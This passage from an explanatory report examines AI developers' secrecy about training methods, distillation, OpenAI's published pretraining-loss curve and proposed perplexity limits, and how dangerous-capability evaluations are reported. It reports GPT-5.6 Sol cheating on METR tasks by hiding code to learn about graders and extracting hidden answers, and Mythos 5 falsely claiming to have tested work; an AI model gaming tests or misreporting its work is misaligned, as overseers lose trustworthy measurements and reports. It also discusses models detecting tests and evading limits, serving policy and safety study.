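Companies usually also have a commercial reason to keep their training methods secret, since publishing them would help competitors build similar models. Outsiders therefore can't tell much about a developer's motives from its secrecy alone, but they can look at cases in which safety and commercial interest would lead to different behaviour. A developer concerned only with safety could show its methods to trusted outsiders who don't build models. It would have no reason to hide results that made its products look bad, and it might delay a product that would show rivals what was possible. Companies can also have a commercial reason to publish, because papers attract investors and talented researchers.

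Anthropic says it delayed releasing its model Claude, at a commercial cost. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT and attracted a very large number of users. The delay is better evidence of a safety motive than an unpublished paper would be, although the explanation comes from Anthropic itself.

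Some training methods improve both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce the answers people prefer. It makes models more helpful and less harmful, and has made them much easier to sell. AI safety researchers have argued about whether developing it counts as safety research. Anthropic maintains that it does, because later safety techniques depended on it, and classes such work as "alignment capabilities", separate from the capabilities research it generally keeps private. A developer with a rule against publishing capabilities research therefore has to decide which category a method belongs to, and has a commercial interest in that decision.

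### How developers became more secretive

Histories of this subject usually start with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, but the company held back the model more than the method. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would withhold the training code, the dataset and the weights of the largest version. OpenAI also released a technical paper, and described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of its earlier model GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. The text came from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and found worthwhile. This gave a skilled team much of what it needed to reproduce the work, and OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers would be able to do so.

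OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse and gave outside researchers access to the larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported some discussion of misuse but no direct evidence of it. The report attributed the discussion to media coverage of the launch, and the people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. It also noted that monitoring forums would be unlikely to detect a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

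By the end, they considered secrecy unworkable because OpenAI had already described GPT-2 and motivated people could replicate it. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, was one of those people. He intended to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He later co-founded Conjecture, the company that kept lists of who could know each secret. Other developers had released larger language models by November, and OpenAI completed its staged release mainly to provide a full test case.

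OpenAI was more open about methods over the next year. In January 2020 its researchers published scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves as its size, data and computing power grow, and in May they published a detailed paper on GPT-3. Wasil and colleagues think GPT-3's release probably helped similar models spread by creating publicity, revealing technical insights and encouraging people to build open-source tools. Several of the researchers behind the scaling laws then left to found Anthropic, which would probably have kept such a paper private under its later policy.

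OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) broke with this openness. It said that GPT-4 was a transformer trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with RLHF, but gave no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". OpenAI planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of transparency. This plan is consistent with a safety motive, but because OpenAI gave both reasons together, readers couldn't tell which details it would have published if competition had not been a concern.

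Even the GPT-4 Technical Report revealed some training details, because OpenAI wanted its test results to be credible. The report disclosed the model's loss figures, and that its pretraining data included part of the training set of a well-known collection of school mathematics problems and, by accident, some of another benchmark. It also said that RLHF had little effect on exam scores, from which rivals could learn that GPT-4's knowledge came mostly from pretraining. Outsiders have estimated some of what the report left out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations and labels the figure "likely".

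Google DeepMind, formed in 2023 when Google merged its two AI laboratories, was slower to change. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested in an interview with *Time* that the industry might have to stop publishing openly because AI was becoming dangerous. In 2025, current and former employees told the *Financial Times* that the company had tightened its publication rules. According to ITdaily's summary of the newspaper's account, *Gemini Above All*, the company gave stricter review to papers that might interest competitors, held some for up to six months, and never published others.

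These restrictions look mostly commercial. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also cites researchers who said the company held back work showing Google's models performing worse. Concern about acceleration can't easily explain that. Google had also been hurt commercially before, when it published the transformer and was then slow to exploit it.

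Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, publish more, but how much they disclose varies. The downloaded files necessarily include the details of the architecture, while the developer decides whether to describe the data and the training. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. It disclosed that each token passes through about 32 billion of the model's parameters and that pretraining covered roughly 30 trillion tokens. The formula above gives 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. Moonshot also described how it used reinforcement learning to teach the model to divide a task among many copies of itself, but it did not release the training data.

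Epoch AI's table has no such estimate for some other open-weight models of 2026, including GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai and Google's Gemma 4, but this may only mean that nobody has done the calculation. A few developers publish much more than Moonshot does. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has published the data and training code of its Olmo models as well as the weights.

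### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

A developer can reveal a lot by announcing what a method achieved, even if it keeps the method itself private. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. Two graphs showed that o1's accuracy rose steadily with the amount of computation used for reinforcement learning and with the time the model spent on each answer.

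When OpenAI announced o1, it left the amounts of computation off its graphs and didn't describe the training tasks, the reward or the algorithm. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons. But the announcement included several complete examples of this reasoning, in which the model noticed mistakes and tried other approaches. Rivals learned that reinforcement learning could greatly improve reasoning, that more of it brought further improvement, and roughly what the resulting text looked like.

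DeepSeek published much of a recipe in January 2025, along with the weights of its model R1. It had first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and a program checked whether each final answer was correct. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

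advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the problems must be neither too easy nor too hard for it. R1-Zero was also rewarded for marking where its reasoning began and ended. Its average score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

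R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For R1, the researchers therefore began by fine-tuning the base model on thousands of readable examples. They then applied reinforcement learning, used the resulting model to help build a set of about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned the base model on that set, and applied reinforcement learning again. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, about the same as o1. The researchers also described trying, without success, to grade each step of the reasoning and to search through a tree of possible steps. Publishing these failures could save other developers from trying the same approaches. DeepSeek did not publish its training data or its full training code.

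It is hard to say how much DeepSeek gained from OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek had published the method of comparing answers within a group in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. Other researchers had been training models on their own successful reasoning since at least 2022, and journalists had been reporting on a reasoning project at OpenAI since late 2023. Someone would probably have combined these ideas soon even without the announcement.

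But the timing suggests that the announcement brought this forward. DeepSeek demonstrated an early reasoning model in November 2024, two months after o1, and Alibaba released one about a week later. Moonshot described a similar method in the same week that DeepSeek published R1. These teams may all have been close already, or o1 may have led them to spend much more on an approach they knew about. A graph showing that accuracy keeps rising with computation can help an engineer justify a large experiment, even if one axis has no numbers. o1 probably saved OpenAI's rivals months rather than years.

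The recipe was useful to a different group of researchers. Within days of R1's release, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect for less than $30 in a small model that played a number game. Nobody had done this in the four months after o1's announcement. We would expect this difference from Shevlane and Dafoe's account of who gains from insights and who gains from code.

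OpenAI could have said less about o1, but selling it would still have revealed some information. Users could see that o1 paused before answering and solved problems earlier models couldn't. Developers who used it through OpenAI's servers paid for the hidden reasoning by the token, so they could tell from their bills how much reasoning it did. To keep this secret, OpenAI would have had to delay the product, as Anthropic did with the first Claude.

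### Distillation

A rival can also copy some of a training method's results without learning the method, through distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the outputs of a "teacher" model. If the sourdough company sold access to its model, a competitor could send it 50,000 descriptions of failed loaves and fine-tune another model on the replies. The competitor's model might acquire much of the same skill, even though the competitor would never see the bakers' logs or the reward rule.

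Distillation is also an ordinary engineering technique. Google researchers developed its original form in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee that a common use of distillation is creating synthetic training data. Finding or making data that improves a model is now a major part of building advanced AI, so a competitor that obtains good answers from a stronger model avoids a substantial part of the work.

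The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an organisation founded by leading AI companies, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, which often breaks the teacher model's terms of use. A company distilling its own model can train the student on the teacher's internal calculations as well as its outputs, whereas an outsider usually has only the outputs. How much the outsider gains depends partly on how many outputs it can collect and how much computing power it has for training.

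Written reasoning is a prime target for distillation because it shows how the teacher model gets from a question to an answer. Companies usually obscure it, but the Forum describes several ways to recover it. A user can ask for worked reasoning on difficult science problems and save each question, answer and explanation together. They can also submit a chain of reasoning and ask the model to criticise and improve it, or ask it to grade someone else's answer and explain its criteria, which reveals how it recognises errors. Honest students, teachers and programmers do all of these things too, which makes distillation hard to detect.

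Distillation speeds up competitors and also creates a misuse risk, because the student doesn't necessarily acquire the teacher's safeguards. According to the Forum, a model distilled for programming can keep strong coding skills but learn little of the teacher's safety training, which could increase the risk of cyberattacks. The Forum's members have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, and the brief contains no measurements of how much ability or safety training students acquire.

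In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. DeepSeek's researchers have said that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. If OpenAI is right, part of R1's success may have come from OpenAI's outputs, which would make R1 weaker evidence of what a clever announcement or a good training recipe can do.

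Anthropic has observed that distillation at scale still takes substantial computing power, according to IAPS, an AI policy research institute. Developers are also improving their defences against it. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) describes a plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to share information about the problem through the Frontier Model Forum. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI said in November that it had strengthened its protections for GPT-6.2.

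Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy, but it also reduces safety because outsiders can't check the reasoning for signs of cheating. A developer could show the reasoning only to evaluators it trusts, which would protect the model nearly as well as hiding it from everyone.

### How long the advantage lasts

If open-weight developers soon match the best closed models, secrecy can't be holding them back for very long. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and measured the lag as the number of days since the last date on which no closed model was significantly better.

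The estimate depends on what counts as catching up. To account for uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled test scores, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of those calculations. If it had required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months. Under that rule, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (151.6 points, April 2026) had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025), but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025).

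The gap between open and closed models may be wider than public tests suggest. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two, although the outside companies that host open models for private testing might account for some of the difference. The gap also varies by subject. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. It has been longer in the past. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, which used the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but that R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came four months after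 OpenAI's preview of o1.

Four to eight months is therefore a rough limit on how long a secret method gives closed developers abilities that nobody else offers openly. It is not an estimate of how long the method itself stays secret, because a rival may reach the same score in another way or by distillation. Secrecy is also only one of several causes of the lag. Closed developers often have far more computing power, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest:

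| Model | Weights | Released | Index score | Training calculations | Confidence in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 126.0 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely |
| DeepSeek-V3 (base model) | Open | December 2024 | 133.1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Confident |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely |

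Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using about an eleventh of the computation if the speculative figure is right. Moonshot evidently had good methods, whether it found them itself, read about them or copied the results from other models. It might have caught up sooner with as many chips as OpenAI, so some of the lag that looks like the effect of secrecy probably comes from a shortage of computing power.

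The estimate also counts from a model's public release, but the developer may have been using the method privately for months by then. If that period is three to nine months, as Kokotajlo guesses, a four-month lag after release would mean that an open equivalent appears seven to thirteen months after discovery. Closed developers sometimes don't release their strongest models, so some methods may have no public result for anyone to match.

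## Pretraining loss as a published measure of progress

A developer can keep a training method private and still publish how well it works. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released figures for its pretraining loss, the average error of a base model in predicting held-out data. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, traces the loss from GPT-3.5 onward. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that developers usually treat such figures as trade secrets. The curve includes a model that OpenAI had not released, so it showed outsiders progress that normally stays hidden until there is a product. Pachocki published it to support a proposal that developers agree on common limits.

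### From predictions to perplexity

Before each token of a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came. For a text of *n* tokens, the cross-entropy loss is

*L* = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where *p*₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. Perplexity is the same information on another scale:

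perplexity = *e*ᴸ.

Suppose the sourdough model is tested on a baker's note that ends "dough needed more time", and it gives those four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.9. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.61, 1.39 and 0.11, which average 0.95. The perplexity is *e* to the power of 0.95, or about 2.6, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.6 equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

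OpenAI's figures are log-perplexities, averaged per token. Training software normally uses natural logarithms. Assuming OpenAI used them, GPT-3.5's 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.69 and GPT-4's 0.91 to 2.48. In base 2, the perplexities would be 1.99 and 1.88, with GPT-4's still lower.

Small differences in loss compound over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.76 gives a typical 1,000-token piece of code a probability about 10⁶⁵ times higher than a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

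### OpenAI's curve

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Recent models | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | An upgraded model | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
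| 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Expected next | Unknown |

The test data come from OpenAI's internal codebase, which makes contamination less likely.

The mathematical results are Pachocki's most striking example. According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. After it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but he says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

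These thresholds are therefore not much use as predictions. OpenAI matched abilities to scores after it had seen both, and Pachocki accepts that nobody could have predicted the abilities from the scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made the same point in response to the post. A score approaching 0.70 may be a reason to test a model more widely, but an evaluator can't use it to decide which tests to run.

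Much of the progress since GPT-4 also does not show up in the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Epoch AI's index of test scores rose by 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, an improvement that someone tracking only the loss would have missed.

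Other evidence also suggests that pretraining stopped improving for a while. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in 2025 that, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 had used less computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5. OpenAI didn't have enough chips to keep making its models a hundred times larger, and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve them. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz describes the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 as a huge leap, and sees a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model.

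### What competitors learn

The curve probably helps competitors most by showing that the leap was possible. After GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, some in the industry believed that larger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. The curve is evidence against this, and shows roughly when OpenAI's models began to improve and by how much. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the acceleration of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. Like the graphs for o1, this could encourage rivals to spend more. Competitors could already see that the GPT-6 models were better, but they couldn't easily tell how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

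Readers can't learn from the curve how to achieve the same result, and the training method remains private. The curve plots loss against time rather than computing power, so readers can't tell whether a lower loss came from a more efficient method or a larger training run. A competitor would also struggle to find its own place on the curve, because it doesn't have OpenAI's test data.

On the day of Pachocki's post, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced that its MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 (a perplexity of 2.27) on OpenAI's test set, which Microsoft had used with permission. The older MAI-1 Base had a loss of 0.878 (a perplexity of 2.41). Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, reports that Suleyman described MAI-2 Base's result as "in the same ballpark" as that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison with OpenAI is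 unusually direct because both companies used the same test and the same tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens. But Microsoft reported the scores itself, and nobody has independently verified them.

Microsoft had also disclosed that it trained MAI-2 Base for 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or 608,000 chip-days. Each disclosure is fairly harmless by itself, but other companies can combine the chip-days with the score to judge how efficient Microsoft's secret method is. They can't do this from OpenAI's curve alone.

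Microsoft probably learned less from the curve than OpenAI's other rivals. It is a major investor in OpenAI and had already compared the two companies' models in private. Suleyman told employees in October that Microsoft's new model was better than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and took a quarter of the computing power to train, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which cited *Business Insider*. He claimed in public only that the two models were close.

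Because of this special relationship, Microsoft's reply is weak evidence that other developers will follow. On 30 November Mowshowitz was still calling on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores. He quotes Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who says he has no inside information but suspects that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contains similar figures for the company's models.

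### Why OpenAI accepted the cost

Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thinks the need for shared safety measures is more urgent. He expects AI systems to help discover better pretraining methods, perhaps leading to many rapid advances as soon as 2027. He also expects AI to speed up safety research, but probably not enough to keep pace. Models will become better at noticing when someone is testing them, and today's methods of checking their goals will become less reliable.

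Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers would then set another limit and milestone. He also wants shared standards for testing new models and challenging their safety arguments before anyone uses the models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he didn't propose a first limit or a date.

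Loss has advantages for this purpose. Developers have to replace ordinary tests as models master them, but they can measure loss on the same data for years. Loss also works the same way whether people or AI systems designed the model. A developer can often predict the final loss of a large training run from smaller runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so the developer could know beforehand that a run was likely to cross a limit.

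Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the publication and hoped other companies would do the same. She called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around. One of her colleagues, speaking personally, was less sure it was the right metric but thought it much better than limiting computing power alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using the same computing power more efficiently. Kokotajlo, who had argued that companies should publish their internal scores, thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic had.

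Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI may have had two less noble motives, staying in the news and becoming the reference point for its competitors. A steep curve may also please investors. These motives don't make the figures less useful to governments, but they are a reason for someone other than OpenAI to choose the common test.

### Comparing scores

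A common test would have to deal with tokenisers first. If one company's tokeniser cuts text into longer pieces than another's, each piece contains more information and is harder to predict, so the loss per token is higher even when the model is just as good. Suleyman suggested that companies may need to report bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = *L* / (*b* × ln 2),

where *b* is the average number of bytes in a token. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80 with tokens that average 4 bytes. It needs 0.29 bits per byte. An equally good model whose tokens average 3.5 bytes would have a loss of 0.70. On Pachocki's scale, the second model would seem to have reached the range where he expects new abilities, although it predicts the text no better than the first.

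This could affect OpenAI's curve, because the company adopted a tokeniser with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for the change. A larger vocabulary usually makes tokens longer, so without a correction the newer models would look slightly worse than they are, and the flat stretch would be partly due to the new tokeniser. The effect may be small for code, since the new vocabulary mainly helped with languages other than English.

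Companies also train on different data. A model trained on a lot of code will do well on OpenAI's test even if it is poor at predicting ordinary prose, and Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-3. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset, though it would have to stay private or it would soon be contaminated. Mowshowitz doesn't think publication should wait for a shared dataset, because how one company's models improve over time matters most at first.

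OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. Chance alone seems unlikely to explain the recent drop, because every model was evaluated on the same dataset and an unusually easy sample would have helped them all. A systematic cause is harder to rule out. For example, newer models may have trained on more code that resembles the test.

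Nobody knows how low the loss can go. Text is inherently somewhat unpredictable, since a programmer, for example, could often have written the next line in several ways. The loss is the sum of this unavoidable part and the model's error. If the unavoidable part is 0.60, an improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 cuts the model's error in half, from 0.16 to 0.08. If it is 0.30, the same improvement cuts the error by only about 17%. Pachocki expects progress to appear slower as the loss nears its minimum, even as small gains bring larger leaps in intelligence, so models might still become much more intelligent even if the loss can fall by only another 0.02.

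### Keeping to a limit

Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, would welcome limits on perplexity, but they think other ways of slowing AI development would work better. They worry that companies could game the measure, because a limit would give companies a reason to make their loss look bad, whereas they normally try to make their test scores look good. For example, a model that gave every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

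An auditor would notice that trick, but a company could be subtler. Suppose a model with a loss of 0.70 learned to give the correct token a probability of only 1 in 20,000 on 1% of occasions. Its average loss would rise to about 0.79, but it might keep most of its ability. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and datasets, and train the model further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. They also point out that it may be unclear in some cases whether a company is cheating, because it might have a legitimate engineering reason to adopt an unusual tokeniser, for example, or to train its model to predict several tokens at once.

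Post-training is a larger gap in the proposal. Written reasoning makes a model much more capable without reducing its perplexity, which Pachocki acknowledges, according to Mint's *Explained*. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build more capable systems despite the limit. The long flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 gives reason to take this worry seriously.

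A limit could also create an overhang, because companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them at full scale. Somebody might steal those methods, or a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues reply that the limit would still delay progress, and that the overhang does net harm only if the later speedup outweighs that delay. This reverses Christiano's trade, since it gains time now and loses some of it later. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research into better pretraining methods as well.

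That would be much harder to enforce without giving up secrecy about training methods. The curve was relatively easy to publish because OpenAI could release its losses without describing how it trained any model. But an auditor checking for hidden ability, or for better methods held in reserve, would need to see the training code. Pachocki doesn't name an auditor in his post.

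## Results of dangerous-capability evaluations

Governments need to know whether a model could help someone grow a virus or break into a hospital's computers, but a falling pretraining loss shows only that the model has become better at prediction. Developers and outside evaluators can publish the results of tests for such abilities in varying detail, from a one-line verdict to the model's full responses.

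### From a verdict to a transcript

The sourdough model from the first section scored 71% on the 200 cases with its scaffold. Suppose it got 88 of 100 fermentation cases right, 42 of 60 shaping cases and 12 of 40 baking cases. The company could report this in four ways.

| Form of result | Sourdough example | Use to outside readers | Use to an attacker, if the subject were dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
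| Verdict | "May diagnose loaves as well as a professional" | Checking that the developer took the precautions it had promised | A hint that the model is worth trying |
| Overall score | 71% | Comparing the model with other models and with people | A way to pick the strongest model |
| Score by topic | Fermentation 88%, shaping 70%, baking 30% | Judging whether the model is strong where it matters | A guide to which steps to trust the model with |
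| Transcripts | The complete diagnosis of one gummy loaf | Finding refusals, broken tools and cheating | The answers themselves, and perhaps the prompts and scaffold |

When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it treated all three models in the family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and judged that none reached High for AI self-improvement. High is the lower of the two danger levels in the company's safety policy, below Critical. Readers can use these verdicts to check which safeguards OpenAI's policy required, but not to tell whether a model barely reached a level or far exceeded it.

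Developers can make a verdict more useful, at almost no risk, by stating how confident they are in it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for general use, while a small number of trusted partners can use Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic judged that the model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but fell short of the next threshold, which concerns novel ones. It also said that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Without these qualifications, readers would have underestimated Anthropic's concern.

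Biosecurity experts and would-be attackers both learn more from scores broken down by topic than from an average, which can conceal whether a model is good at the laboratory step that stops most beginners. STREAM, a reporting standard published by McCaslin and colleagues in August 2025, gives the example of a fictional model that averages 47.3% on a biology test but scores 68.8% in its best run, with the additional correct answers concentrated in the two most worrying subjects. The best run used a prompt with a more academic framing. Reporting that detail helps readers interpret the score, but it also shows an attacker how to phrase a request.

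The danger of publishing a transcript depends mostly on its subject. A good answer to a question about enhancing a pathogen is a set of instructions. Anthropic's card, by contrast, describes five occasions when Mythos 5 fell short of a human researcher, including one when it falsely claimed to have tested some work end to end. These descriptions hardly help an attacker, and they are better evidence about whether the model could automate AI research than another percentage score would be.

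### Three time horizons for one model

A single number can also depend heavily on a rule that readers never see. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

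METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

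| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. In a hypothetical test, a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four without cheating, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Because the time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, it is shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two. If the model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks in the test, the evaluator has to extrapolate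 to longer ones.

No rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheats is obviously right. Counting them as failures can underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for finding flaws in the test. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

The confidence intervals don't solve the problem either, because they account for chance but not for the choice of rule. The interval for the usual rule excludes both of the other estimates. Quoting only the lowest figure would have placed Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer, while quoting only the highest would have credited it with nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

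METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research, because it also had the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This conclusion was therefore more reliable than the figures. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

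### What readers need to know about a score

A model's name doesn't always show which version was tested. OpenAI released another version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 and assessed it again, so a score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" could belong to either version. Developers also test unfinished versions, which may be weaker than the one they release.

Readers need to know which safeguards were on during an evaluation. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI turned off the filters that block hazardous biology questions, and the model scored higher on three benchmarks than any SecureBio had previously tested. With the filters off, SecureBio could estimate what was available to someone who had found a way around them, rather than what an ordinary user could get. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both ways, and note that a model can even score higher with its safety measures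 than without them, as OpenAI's o1 did on two chemical and biological tests.

Test results also depend on how much reasoning effort the model uses. In August, OpenAI ran its safety tests, such as those for forbidden content, at the model's lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way. It ran its capability tests at the highest setting to find the upper limit. Both choices are sensible, but an attacker can choose the highest setting, and a good safety score at the lowest setting is weak evidence of safety at the highest. Better scaffolding and more attempts can also raise a capability score, from 47.3% to 63.7% in the standard's fictional example.

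A score also needs a human baseline and a measure of uncertainty. Evaluators often approximate a 95% confidence interval with

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the proportion of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. For the sourdough model, this gives a range of about 65% to 77%. Professional bakers averaged 68%, so the test doesn't show that the model is better than they are, although it does show that the model is probably above the company's 60% cut-off.

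### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

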